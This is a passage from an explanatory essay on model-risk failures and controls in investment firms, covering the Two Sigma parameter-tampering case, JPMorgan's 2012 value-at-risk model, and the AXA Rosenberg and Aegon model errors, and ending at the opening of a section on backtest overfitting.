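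The effect grows with the number of models. If fourteen models all copied the same forecast in this way, x would account for about 97% of the variance of the total, while the fund believed it accounted for one fifteenth. This is an extreme case, and the SEC doesn't allege that it happened. But the SEC does say that the changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that departed from its intended strategies, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

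### Gains, losses and penalties

A bet that is larger than intended can still make money. The SEC's order reports that some funds and accounts underperformed by about $165 million, while others overperformed by more than $400 million. Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says*, relaying an October 2023 *Wall Street Journal* story, gave slightly different early figures of $170 million in losses, which fell largely on clients, and $450 million in gains in funds where employees invest alongside outsiders.

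Overall, the portfolios came out at least $235 million ahead. But an adviser owes its duty to each client, so gains in some accounts don't make up for losses in others. During the investigation, Two Sigma voluntarily repaid the $165 million those clients had lost. Because the gains exceeded the losses, a manager who watched only the firm's total profit would have seen no sign of a problem, and an alarm set for a large overall loss would not have gone off.

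Calculating what Two Sigma owed required estimating how each account would have performed with the approved parameters. A firm whose employees have overwritten parameters without keeping the earlier values may have to reconstruct those values first.

The penalties came to $90 million, divided equally between two affiliated companies. They covered both the open database and a separate violation involving Two Sigma's agreements with departing employees. These had required people to state that they hadn't filed a complaint with any government agency. The SEC didn't claim that the agreements had kept anyone quiet about celFS. Still, staff had raised a problem inside the firm without getting it fixed, and the firm was discouraging the obvious next step, a complaint to the regulator.

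### The charges against Jian Wu

The January 2025 order dealt with the firm. On 11 September 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC brought separate cases against the researcher, Jian Wu, who had joined Two Sigma in 2018. The following account is based on their allegations.

In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Wu built models, got them approved and then secretly changed their parameters. It also accuses him of testing models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. The indictment charges him with one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. In its civil complaint, the SEC says Wu told the firm that at least fourteen models were producing unique forecasts when his changes had made them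 effectively replicate other models. The SEC wants to make him give up the money he gained and pay a penalty, and to bar him from working for investment advisers.

According to Stempel, employees noticed in 2023 that Wu's models were more closely correlated with other models than they should have been, and the firm began to investigate. Wu then allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. If so, he could still write to the database after his colleagues had become suspicious. A firm that suspects tampering should freeze and copy the parameters before it questions anyone.

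Wu's pay for 2022 was about $23.5 million. Two Sigma later cancelled $8 million of performance grants for 2021 and 2022, but by September 2025 it had not recovered $17.8 million of cash bonuses for those years.

Wu filed a court petition in December 2023 asking the firm to name the employees who had talked about him to investors and journalists. In it, he denied responsibility for the losses, blamed Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls", and said that researchers commonly made unapproved changes to models they had designed. The petition was closed in 2024, according to the West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

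The SEC's order supports Wu's claim that the controls were weak, since it found that the firm had no adequate written policies to address the weakness. If employees really did commonly change their own parameters, it is also harder to define which changes were "unauthorised". But the prosecutors' case depends on deception as well as access. If Wu told the firm that copied forecasts were original, chose test data to mislead it and then hid what he had done, the fact that his colleagues also edited their models would hardly help him. Wu was not a party to the firm's settlement, so its findings don't decide his case.

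Neither case seems to have progressed much. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges. By early December 2026, there was no public report of an arrest, plea or trial, or of a judgment in the SEC's lawsuit.

### Why the tickets didn't stop the changes

The ticket system makes sense as a response to the accident of May 2022. When somebody overwrites the wrong parameters by mistake, a ticket helps colleagues find out who did it and when, so they can restore the old values. The person who made the mistake has good reason to cooperate.

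A reader may not be able to tell from a ticket that someone deliberately made an improper parameter change, because a ticket typically contains whatever its author types. "Updated parameters after retraining" would be a normal description of a routine change, and it would read the same if one parameter had gone from 0.8 to 0. To notice the difference, a reader would need to see the old and new values side by side, along with the effect on the forecast. Someone would also have to be responsible for checking this information.

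Even an automatic log of every write to the database would have been only a partial safeguard. It would have been more accurate than a ticket, because it would include changes the author didn't mention, and it might have deterred some researchers if they knew about it. But it wouldn't have kept a bad parameter out of a live model. If nobody read the entry, the model would have kept trading with the new value for as long as it would have without a log. A record works as a control only if someone other than the author has to review it and can block or reverse the change.

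According to his petition, Wu earned $2.8 million in 2021, so his pay for 2022 was more than eight times as much. Before approving an award of that size, Two Sigma could have had someone independent confirm that the models behind it were still running with their approved parameters. By the end of 2022, the ticket system had been running for about six months. The check would have taken a few days, and more than $20 million was at stake.

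Records that nobody reads can also do some harm. A manager who hears that the firm now tracks parameter changes may reasonably assume that somebody is checking them and turn to other problems. It is not known whether this happened at Two Sigma, but the firm repaired the database more than a year after the first tickets.

### Which control would have caught the first change?

Restricting who could write to celFS would have been the most direct remedy. In November 2021, a researcher without write access would have had to ask an engineer to load new parameters, as researchers already did with code. Restricting access would also have made the May 2022 accident much less likely.

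However, an engineer can't tell whether a file with millions of numbers is correct by looking at it. If the engineer simply loads whatever arrives, a researcher can send altered parameters through the proper channel and they will go live after a short delay. Machine-learning models also need frequent retraining, and researchers would have to wait for an engineer each time. A firm can avoid most of the waiting by giving write access only to the training program. Researchers could then change a parameter only by changing the program or its data, and the firm can put both under review.

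The engineer's problem is easier to solve with an approved version to compare the file against. Every night, a program could hash each model's live parameters, as for a version record, and compare the result with the hash of the approved set. It would have reported a mismatch the morning after the first change in November 2021. This wouldn't have prevented the change, but it would have limited the damage to about a day's trading if somebody had acted on the report. Two Sigma could have started these checks in 2019, while it decided what to do about access, because researchers wouldn't have had to work any differently. The approved hashes would have to be stored where researchers couldn't change them, and the report would have to go to someone other than the researchers.

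If Wu is right about his colleagues, the first night's report would have listed his change among many other mismatches, and the firm would have had to sort out the harmless ones before the alarm was of much use. Retraining causes a similar problem because each new set of parameters has a new hash.

This problem can be avoided for decorrelation parameters because anyone who has both series can calculate the right value. In the example, it is the covariance of s and x divided by the variance of x, or 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8. After a retraining, the value might change to 0.78 or 0.83, and a program could accept either value but flag a stored value of 0.

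A firm can also monitor the correlation itself, which is roughly how Two Sigma's employees discovered the problem. If two forecasts are unrelated, their measured correlation over n independent days will usually be within about 1/√n of zero, and very rarely more than 3/√n away. A correlation of 0.8 exceeds 3/√n after 15 trading days, or three weeks. Reducing the parameter only from 0.8 to 0.6 would produce a correlation of about 0.32, which takes about 90 trading days to exceed that threshold. Forecasts that change slowly from day to day would need longer, but forecasts for thousands of shares provide more evidence each day. Two Sigma's employees discovered the problem about 21 months after the first alleged change, so a routine test would very likely have found it sooner. The test would also have worked whether the altered parameter came through the database, an engineer or an approved change.

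Adding a second approver would have achieved the least of any control by itself, even though it most resembles separation of duties. Two Sigma already had an approval procedure for small changes, and the researcher could bypass it. The database has to enforce the approval, so that a new value has no effect until a second person releases it.

With that in place, the approver would have seen a request to change a parameter from 0.8 to 0 and had good reason to ask why. The answer might still have been misleading. Prosecutors allege that Wu chose test data that misrepresented his models, and an approver who relied on such a test would have seen a model that appeared accurate and original. As with the customer data that Muralidhar and colleagues used, the reviewer needs a test set that the developer neither chose nor saw.

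## JPMorgan's 2012 loss model: a change approved under pressure

Unlike the Two Sigma researcher, who prosecutors say bypassed his firm's approval procedure, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase put its new model through the bank's review in January 2012. The reviewers approved the model despite flaws they knew about, and the unit's measured risk immediately halved. The unit's portfolio tripled in size between the start of the year and the end of March, and the unit lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

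The model was a statistical calculation in a set of Excel spreadsheets and did not use machine learning. It is still a useful case for anyone who runs machine-learning forecasts, because the bank replaced a forecasting model during a crisis, at the urging of people who wanted a lower forecast.

The most detailed account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents and drew heavily on the report the bank's own task force had published that January. Several former London employees refused to be interviewed, so much of the traders' side comes from their emails.

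### A forecast of bad days

Value at risk is a forecast of the loss that a portfolio will exceed on only a small share of days. JPMorgan used a 95% level, so it expected to lose more than the forecast on 5% of trading days, or 12 to 13 a year.

To make the forecast, the bank took the market movements of the previous 264 trading days, calculated what each would do to its current positions, and averaged the 33 worst results, or one eighth of the total. If gains and losses follow a bell curve, that average is about 1.65 standard deviations below the mean, and only 5% of days are worse.

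The method assumes that next month will resemble the past year. It also depends on measuring each past movement correctly, which the new model apparently did not do.

### Who asked for the new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe bonds. The office also had a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to repay their debts. It bought this insurance on some companies and sold it on others.

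In 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky holdings more heavily and determines how much capital the bank needs. On 22 December, Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio's trading, sent the head of the office a plan to cut the total by $13 billion within about three months. Of this, $7 billion would come from changing models rather than holding less risk. The value-at-risk model accounted for only $0.5 billion of the $7 billion.

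Martin-Artajo had already asked Patrick Hagan, a mathematician who worked with the traders, to design a new value-at-risk model. Hagan had never built one. He told the investigators that he did the work in October and November 2011 and felt "rushed". The bank said that its policy allowed a business unit's own employee to design the unit's risk model, though this was somewhat unusual.

The traders and Hagan had an argument for a lower figure. Hagan pointed out that the bank's losses had not exceeded the old forecast on any day in the previous year. If the forecast had been right and the days independent, the chance of this over 250 days would have been 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 1 in 370,000. The old method therefore probably overstated the risk of an ordinary day. However, Hagan seems to have been describing the whole bank, whose quiet year is weak evidence about one fast-growing portfolio.

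Hagan predicted in his paper on the new method that it would generally give higher figures. It gave lower ones, and he couldn't explain exactly why because he had never fully understood the old model. A reviewer should have questioned the discrepancy.

### From the breach to the approval

The office had a value-at-risk limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had one of $125 million. On 9 January 2012, the office's value-at-risk was $88 million and the bank's was $123 million. The traders kept buying insurance, and on 16 January both exceeded their limits. The bank stayed over its limit for four days.

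A breach should prompt questions about whether the positions are too risky, but the emails that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained are mostly about the model. On 20 January the office's chief risk officer told John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that the new model was the most important remedy and would cut the office's figure by 44%, to $57 million. Three days later Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, raised the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January, by which time they expected the new model to be in use. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

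The Model Review Group, which JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described as independent, belonged to the bank's central risk division and not to the Chief Investment Office. The group noticed that the model relied on manual work in spreadsheets, called this "error prone", and asked the developers for plans to fix the problems, with completion dates. Nobody set any dates, and the developers never finished the work.

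The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months and looked into any differences. This time the reviewers didn't compare the two sets of results, and they did only limited backtesting because the office lacked the data for more. On 27 January staff from both sides agreed by email that if the January tests looked all right, they would start using the model before the review was complete. The model was approved on 30 January. The bank's task force later found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the pressure, and that this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

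| Date in 2012 | Old model | New model | Office's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | $88m | Not in use | $95m |
| 27 January | $132m | $66m | $105m (temporary) |
| 6 April | $192m | $68m | $95m |

The gap between the new figure and the old one widened as the portfolio grew. The investigators say the new figure was 30% to 50% lower until May, but by their own numbers it was 65% lower on 6 April.

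### Dividing by the sum

Part of the fall came from an arithmetic error. The model used the daily changes in hazard rates, relative to their level. Hazard rates express how likely a company is to default. According to Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, a spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The site is weak evidence by itself, but its account fits the task force's finding that the error probably halved the measured volatility.

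Suppose a rate rises from 4% to 5%. The average of the two is 4.5% and the sum is 9%.

Intended: (5 − 4) ÷ 4.5 = 22.2%

With the error: (5 − 4) ÷ 9 = 11.1%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halves every change. If a portfolio's gains and losses are proportional to these changes, the mistake also halves each simulated loss and the average of the worst 33.

Dividing by the average is a reasonable choice because a rise from 4% to 5% and a fall back to 4% then have the same size. If the formula divided by the starting rate, the rise would be 25% and the fall 20%. The average also gives a result close to the natural logarithm of the ratio, another standard measure of relative change, which is 22.3% for 5 ÷ 4. A reviewer who typed these two rates into the spreadsheet and got 11.1% would have known that something was wrong.

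It is unclear how much of the drop in value at risk this error caused. A halving fits the figures for 27 January, but it can't explain the whole gap on 6 April. Hagan told the investigators that his method generally gave results about 20% lower than the old one, and he was "very surprised" to learn that the figure had fallen by 50%.

### A spreadsheet in daily use

Hagan also ran the model. He said he never received enough money to build a database that would feed in the trades automatically, so he entered data into several spreadsheets by hand every trading day, often for hours. A passage from the task force's report, reproduced in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, describes someone copying data from one spreadsheet and pasting it into the next. Hagan didn't notice the faulty results until April or May.

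The task force found that people had frequently changed the formulas and code without enough control. The model also included a component that Hagan had designed and the reviewers had never tested or approved. The model the bank ran therefore differed slightly from the one it had approved, and it may have changed again by spring. In April a London risk officer discovered that a problem with market data had made the reported figure about $10 million too low for five business days.

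Spreadsheets are prone to this because they usually keep data, formulas and results in one file. Pasting a column of numbers in the wrong place can overwrite a formula, and the sheet will still produce a plausible total. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) notes that other users can add errors as a file circulates. A nightly hash check, like the one that would have helped Two Sigma, works on a spreadsheet only if the firm keeps the daily data in a separate file and hashes only the formulas.

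It was reasonable to try out the idea in a spreadsheet, but the bank should not have used the prototype to check whether a trading unit was within its limits or to produce a number for its quarterly filings.

### The limit that stayed at $95 million

When a new model changes the scale of a forecast, any limit on that forecast has to change too. Someone at JPMorgan recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million, but the bank was already reviewing all of the office's limits and left this one unchanged. Ina Drew, who ran the office, told the investigators that "everything can't happen at once". At the 27 January ratio between the two models, a limit of $95 million on the new model was equivalent to about $190 million on the old one. The old model's figure for 6 April was $192 million, and the office was still comfortably within its limit.

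The face value of the portfolio's contracts, after offsetting opposite positions, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Bruno Iksil, the senior trader, wrote in March that the need to reduce value at risk had stopped him from selling as much insurance as he wanted.

Another measure, the comprehensive risk measure, did show the danger. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. In early March the bank's central analysts put it at $6.3 billion for Iksil's portfolio, up from about $2 billion seven weeks before. Peter Weiland, the office's chief market risk officer, passed this on to Martin-Artajo and commented that the numbers looked like "garbage", which he said meant unreliable. The figure was close to the eventual loss partly by luck, because it estimated an extreme case, but the speed of the increase should still have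 worried Weiland. Martin-Artajo's superior in London was already thinking about the models behind the capital figures, and had written the day before, "We need to win on the methodology".

The trading finally stopped because of a much simpler limit, which capped how much the office could lose if the extra interest that investors demand for default risk rose by a tenth on every position. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), this was the only risk limit that the office's managers heeded. Drew learned on 23 March that the traders had exceeded it and ordered them to stop trading. A limit like this leaves out a lot, but it gives a trading desk less to dispute.

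Losses kept growing while the bank closed out the positions, partly because other investors knew what it held and traded against it. The bank went back to the old model in May 2012. In 2013 it agreed to pay regulators $1.02 billion for failures that went well beyond the model.

### Which safeguard failed?

There is strong evidence that the bank's reviewers lacked rigour. They saw that the spreadsheets were unsafe and approved them anyway, and they didn't ask why measured risk had halved. US guidance from 2011 already called for effective challenge, which the reviewers did not provide. Their lack of rigour and standing may not fully explain the failure, because the bank may not have separated the duties properly either.

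The evidence about the reviewers' standing is more mixed. The task force wrote that some risk managers "did not feel empowered to ask hard questions", but it was describing staff inside the Chief Investment Office. The Model Review Group could have refused to approve the model, and there is no sign that anyone overruled it. It may have expected to lose an argument with a unit whose problem had already reached the chief executive. After the losses, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a board committee asked for more systematic reports to directors on model approvals and breached limits, which would give reviewers another way to raise objections.

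The separation covered only the approval. Hagan, who reported to the traders, designed and built the model, loaded its data and ran it. Keith Stephan, a market risk officer in the same office, was listed as a co-author of the new model and also recommended approving it quickly to resolve the breach. If someone outside the office had run the model each day, they would have had to understand the spreadsheets and might well have found the error within weeks.

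The reviewers could have found the formula error most easily by testing the implementation, recalculating a few results from the written method without using Hagan's spreadsheets. Change records would have helped less. They would have exposed the unapproved component and shown when the faulty formula first appeared, but if the formula was already there on the day of approval, a nightly comparison with the approved version would have missed it.

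More time would have helped if the bank had kept using the old model to enforce the limit in the meantime. The Atlanta Fed published both versions of GDPNow for almost two months before it switched. If JPMorgan had done something similar, the old model would have shown the office over its limit continuously from mid-January. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, believes that the traders would then have had to reduce their risk. That seems likely but not certain, because Dimon might have approved another higher limit. He told the investigators that he could normally do so in seconds.

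The senior people all had the crucial fact. Dimon and Hogan were told, in the email asking them to raise the limit, that the new model would cut the office's figure by 44%. The regulator also received copies of such emails and asked no questions. The bank needed a rule for what to do with that information.

Forensic Legibility attributes the problem to letting a unit propose changes to the measure that constrains it. That is fair, but banning such proposals would cause difficulties, because the people who trade a product often know best where its model is wrong. A narrower rule would prevent a unit from ending a limit breach by changing models. The unit would first have to get back under its limit as measured by the old model, and someone outside the unit would set a new limit before the new model took effect. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations made a related recommendation,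 to investigate models that substantially lower measured risk.

Such a rule would have been expensive for the traders. In January, Iksil estimated that shrinking the portfolio to satisfy the bank's standard capital model would cost $590 million, less than a tenth of what the bank went on to lose. Under the office's own version of the model, he estimated the cost could be as little as $100 million.

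## AXA Rosenberg and Aegon: model errors that reached investors

JPMorgan's faulty model measured a portfolio of the bank's own investments, but when an asset manager's model contains a mistake, its clients pay for it and can rarely detect it themselves. The SEC found that AXA Rosenberg told clients about an error more than nine months after an employee discovered it, and that some of Aegon's American subsidiaries never told investors about errors in their models. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

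### A missing conversion at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a California firm, managed about $70 billion at the end of 2009 (Stempel, 2011). Its research company, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, supplied the model that made the group's investment decisions. One part of the model forecast which shares would do well, and another estimated their risks. A third, the optimizer, weighed the forecasts against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

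In April 2007 the research center released a new risk model. Two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), some parts of the risk model sent figures as decimals (0.20) and others as percentages (20). The optimizer should have converted the decimals but didn't, so it gave far too little weight to common factor risks, which affect many shares at once, such as all those in one industry or country.

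The exact formula isn't public, but an invented example shows how such a mistake works. A fund holds equal amounts of 100 shares. Each share has a company-specific risk of 30% a year and an industry risk of 20%. The company-specific risks are independent, so they largely cancel out, leaving 30 ÷ √100 = 3%. If all 100 companies produce oil, the industry risk stays at 20% and the total is √(3² + 20²) = 20.2%. If the fund spreads the shares over ten unrelated industries, the industry risk falls to 20 ÷ √10 = 6.3% and the total to 7.0%. With the error, the optimizer uses 0.2% instead of 20% for the industry risk.

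| Portfolio | Correct risk | Risk with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 oil companies | 20.2% | 3.007% |
| Ten companies in each of ten industries | 7.0% | 3.001% |

The two portfolios now look equally safe, so the optimizer would fill the fund with oil companies if their forecast returns were even slightly higher. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain that their portfolios held too much in certain industries.

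The research center ran simulations before the release, but nobody independent checked the programmers' code. A simulation with real shares produces a plausible portfolio, and people would have expected a new risk model to change the results. In a test with 100 oil companies, by contrast, a reviewer can work out the answer beforehand. In June 2009 an employee comparing the next version of the risk model with the current one noticed odd results and traced them to the missing conversion.

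Stempel reports that lawyers for the investors dated the error to January 2007, three months earlier than the SEC did. Perhaps the programmers wrote the code in January and the firm began using it in April. A version record should hold both dates, because only the date of first use determines which clients the firm owes money.

### Who kept the error quiet

The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Barr Rosenberg refused, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). Rosenberg was the firm's co-founder and chairman, owned or controlled 21% of it, and had written the original model. He told the staff to delay the correction until the new risk model came out and to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether to inform the group's chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

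Rosenberg ordered no analysis of what the error was costing clients, so he had no good basis for treating it as small. Software teams do often save small fixes for the next release, and a rushed repair can add new mistakes.

He also led what the SEC calls a "micro group" of trusted employees. Only its members had full access to the code, and none had compliance duties. They could fix the model and decide who was told, while everyone else saw only the effects of any fault. A London team that reported to the chief investment officer had been testing the model since at least the start of 2009 because clients were unhappy. By August it was close to finding the error, and in early September some research staff admitted that the error existed.

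On 24 September the firm's investment committee approved a change to the risk model, but some members didn't know that there had been an error or that the change would correct it. A firm can make this less likely by labelling every change as a correction or an improvement, and having someone outside the group check the label against the code and the change in results.

In October a director asked Rosenberg about the model's poor performance, and he replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes. An employee told the chief executive in late November, by which time the firm had corrected all the portfolios. The firm then investigated and took legal advice. It told SEC staff on 31 March 2010, the day they arrived for an examination, and wrote to clients on 15 April that "common-factor risks were significantly underrepresented" (quoted by Charette). Nearly half of the delay in disclosure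 came after the chief executive knew.

AXA Rosenberg had a written rule that staff must report any control failure that cost $25,000, or could cost $100,000, to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel. The employee instead reported the error to the man who controlled the code. Losses eventually came to $216,806,864 in 608 of the group's 1,421 portfolios.

PLANADVISER's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* quotes Robert Khuzami, then the SEC's head of enforcement, as saying that such groups exist because firms isolate their models to protect trade secrets. The London team's work suggests that outsiders can test a model without seeing all its code, but the team needed months to do it. A firm could instead give one independent reviewer full access under a confidentiality agreement.

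AXA Rosenberg repaid the losses and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. The SEC (2012) describes the cases against them as its first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model. It took no action against a former senior executive who had argued for telling the chief executive and later cooperated with investigators. The firm and Rosenberg also agreed to a $65 million settlement with investors, which still needed court approval when Stempel reported it. By June 2011 the firm managed only $29 billion, partly because clients had left over the error.

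### Aegon's single analyst

A small group controlled the model at AXA Rosenberg, but a single analyst controlled the models at Aegon USA Investment Management, in Iowa. From 2010 the analyst built them for a range of funds and accounts that the firm's Transamerica affiliates sold. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AEGON USA Investment Management, LLC* (2018), the analyst had recently earned an MBA but had no experience managing portfolios and no formal training in financial modelling.

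The analyst also managed several of the funds day to day, although until March 2012 the prospectuses named a senior colleague as sole portfolio manager. When asked to approve a description of how some of the funds invested, the colleague forwarded it to another employee with the message "Help." He objected when he learned that he had been named as one fund's manager, but the chief investment officer wouldn't remove his name. A firm can also list independent reviewers who don't review anything, so an auditor should ask what each of them has done.

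In autumn 2011, internal auditors warned that the firm had no formal controls on model development and that errors might go unseen. Managers estimated they could fix this by 31 March 2012. The firm launched three more funds before it adopted a written validation policy in July 2013.

Before the first of these launches, a risk employee complained by email that the firm was putting "the cart before the horse". The firm arranged a "peer review", but it wasn't meant to cover the model's logic, method or formulas, or to finish before the launch. Still, within three days of the launch the reviewers had found that the model's allocation weights didn't add up to 100%. The firm corrected the errors they found but didn't look for more until summer 2013, even though such a basic mistake was a good reason to suspect others.

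Meanwhile, the affiliates marketed the funds as "emotionless" and told brokers that a quantitative strategy "limits the potential for human error". The firm eventually found more than 50 errors in the models, including inconsistent formulas and plain numbers in place of percentages, such as 1.77 instead of 1.77%. The missing percent sign made the number a hundred times too large, whereas AXA Rosenberg's error made numbers too small.

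The firm stopped relying on one fund's model in September 2013 without telling the funds' boards, its affiliates or investors. Two affiliates found out by early March 2014. That month, the prospectuses mentioned a model for the first time, saying that the funds "may" use one. In May the firm asked a third affiliate, Transamerica Financial Advisors, to replace the words "using a quantitative econometric model" in its brochures with "using a combination of qualitative and quantitative factors". The affiliate didn't ask why, and learned of the errors only in August. When the boards ended the firm's contract in March 2015, investors learned of the decision but not of the errors.

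The four companies paid $97.6 million: $53.3 million in forfeited gains, $8.0 million in interest and $36.3 million in penalties. According to the SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018), former executives Bradley Beman and Kevin Giles also paid $65,000 and $25,000, respectively. A later update to the SEC's *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022) records that investors had received $93.1 million by the time the SEC closed the compensation fund in June 2024.

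These payments refunded fees and commissions. The case also covered misleading statements about dividends and another firm's false performance record, so the payments don't measure what the errors cost. The SEC didn't estimate how much the errors changed the funds' returns.

### Deciding what to report, and to whom

At both firms, people who had reason to be embarrassed by an error decided who would hear about it. Whoever publishes the forecasts should therefore also be responsible for corrections, and should not answer to the modellers. Anyone who finds an error should report it directly to this publisher, who then decides, by a fixed deadline, whether clients need to know.

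American law requires something similar of credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), an agency must have procedures for promptly publishing notice of any significant model error that may change current ratings. It must also disclose which version of its method it used for each rating. The rule doesn't apply to asset managers, but it would work well for them too.

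Insurance Journal's *S&P Balks at SEC Proposal to Disclose Rating Errors* (2011) reports that Standard & Poor's objected to the SEC defining a "significant" error, arguing that the SEC would be substituting its own judgement for the agency's. The rule doesn't define the term, so each firm must decide which errors are significant. A publisher who doesn't understand the model may alarm clients over trivial errors, or accept a modeller's assurance that a serious one is trivial. A validator should therefore estimate an error's effect before the publisher decides.

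The publisher also has to say which past results the error affected. A firm that keeps dated versions of its code can start by finding the one in which the error first appeared. It runs a test that exposes the error, such as the portfolio of 100 oil companies, on a stored version from the middle of the period. If that version fails, the error began there or earlier, and if it passes, the error began later. Each run halves the number of versions left to search, so 64 versions need about six runs, provided the error stayed in the code once it appeared.

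Next, the firm checks its release log, which should show which version it used for each portfolio and when. Suppose a hypothetical firm released a faulty version on 2 April 2007 and corrected it on 24 September 2009 for American portfolios and on 2 November 2009 for the rest.

| Portfolio | Client's dates | Faulty version in use |
|---|---|---|
| A, American | January 2005 to February 2007 | Never |
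| B, American | January 2005 onwards | 2 April 2007 to 24 September 2009 |
| C, Japanese | June 2008 onwards | June 2008 to 2 November 2009 |
| D, American | October 2009 onwards | Never |

If the firm assumed the error ended everywhere on 24 September, it would leave out more than five weeks of client C's losses. AXA Rosenberg also corrected its American portfolios first.

The last step is to estimate what each client lost. AXA Rosenberg hired Cornerstone Research, an economic analysis firm, which estimated how much extra common factor risk each account carried each month. It worked out how that exposure affected returns, applied the result to the money in the account, and carried the gain or loss forward as if the client had reinvested it. For example, if an account had 5 percentage points too much in an industry that fell 4% relative to the alternatives, it lost 0.05 × 4% = 0.2% that month,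 or $200,000 on $100 million. A firm that kept both its old data and its old code could rerun the optimizer with the conversion in place and compare the portfolios directly.

Two Aegon funds launched in November 2012 used versions of an earlier fund's model, so each version record needs to name the version it came from. Otherwise, someone who finds an error in the earlier fund's model may never check the others. The log should also show when managers ignored the model, because a model error can't have caused a decision that a person made without it.

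Transamerica Financial Advisors also sold strategies from F-Squared Investments, a firm without such records. F-Squared advertised results going back to April 2001. In 2014, after an article questioned those results, the affiliate asked for corrected figures. F-Squared replied that it lacked the necessary information for dates before 2003, which meant it couldn't recalculate 21 months of the performance it had been advertising. The affiliate still took no action.

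### What a small manager can do instead

A fair objection to separating duties is that a fund manager with six employees can't have separate teams for data, modelling, validation and publication, though neither AXA Rosenberg nor Aegon was small. American law allows for differences between firms to some extent. Registered advisers must have written compliance procedures, but the SEC tells them to design these around their own operations. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2018) took the Aegon case to mean that advisers who use quantitative models need policies to ensure that the models work as intended.

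One substitute is to hire an outside reviewer, who can examine the method, recalculate results and question assumptions that everyone in the firm shares. But the reviewer sees the model only on certain dates. If a reviewer had visited AXA Rosenberg every January, the April 2007 error would have run for nine months before the next visit. The firm also pays the reviewer and chooses what the reviewer sees. To address the conflict of interest created by payment, the SEC barred AXA Rosenberg from dismissing its compliance consultant without the approval of SEC staff and a majority of the board. The consultant also couldn't take other work from the firm for two years after the engagement. A small manager could put similar terms in a contract, with an independent director or a major client in the SEC's place.

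Peer code review costs less and can cover every change. A second programmer reads the code before release and has a good chance of noticing a missing conversion. The reviewer must not have helped write it. AXA Rosenberg had two programmers on the faulty code, but they worked on it together. Colleagues may also share a misunderstanding about the method, and they usually have the same boss. The employee who found AXA Rosenberg's error did what a good peer reviewer should, but Rosenberg told him to keep quiet.

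An automated release check is a program that blocks every new version until it passes a set of tests, however busy people are. A one-line test would have stopped Aegon's model when its weights didn't add up to 100%. A test that rejects any weight above 1 will catch 1.77 entered instead of 1.77%, but it will miss 0.5 entered instead of 0.5%. Storing the unit with each number and having the program reject calculations that combine different units is safer. Even then, the tests cover only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a developer who can edit them can switch off the one that fails. The manager should keep them where the developer can't change them, as Two Sigma should have done with its parameters.

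A small manager could reasonably start with automated checks and peer review, and pay for an outside review once a year and before any major change. None of these ensures that clients hear about an error. For that, the manager could automatically send each entry in its error log to an outside party with the right to contact clients, such as an independent director or a compliance firm. The boards of Aegon's funds might have played this part, and they asked for the relevant information in spring 2014, but they depended on the managers to provide it.

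## A study of 888 trading algorithms: why discarded trials need a record

A careful reviewer could have found the model errors at AXA Rosenberg and Aegon by testing the code. But a forecast can be worthless even if its code is correct. If a researcher tries a hundred versions and keeps the one that did best on past data, part of that version's score is luck, and a reviewer who sees only that version can't tell how much.

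Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, compare this to an email fraud. Suppose a swindler emails 10,240 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next month and the other half that it will fall. Each month he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. They could not detect the trick from their own emails, because they would need to know about the other 10,230 people. A researcher who discards failed versions without recording them can mislead a firm in much the same way, usually without meaning to.

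### What backtests predicted at Quantopian

Investors often score a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio. This is the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment, such as Treasury bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. If a strategy beats Treasury bills by 0.5% in an average month, with a standard deviation of 2%, its monthly ratio is 0.25. Multiplying by √12 gives an annual ratio of 0.87.

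A measured ratio always includes some luck. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the ratio measured over y years will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years of data and 1.41 for six months.

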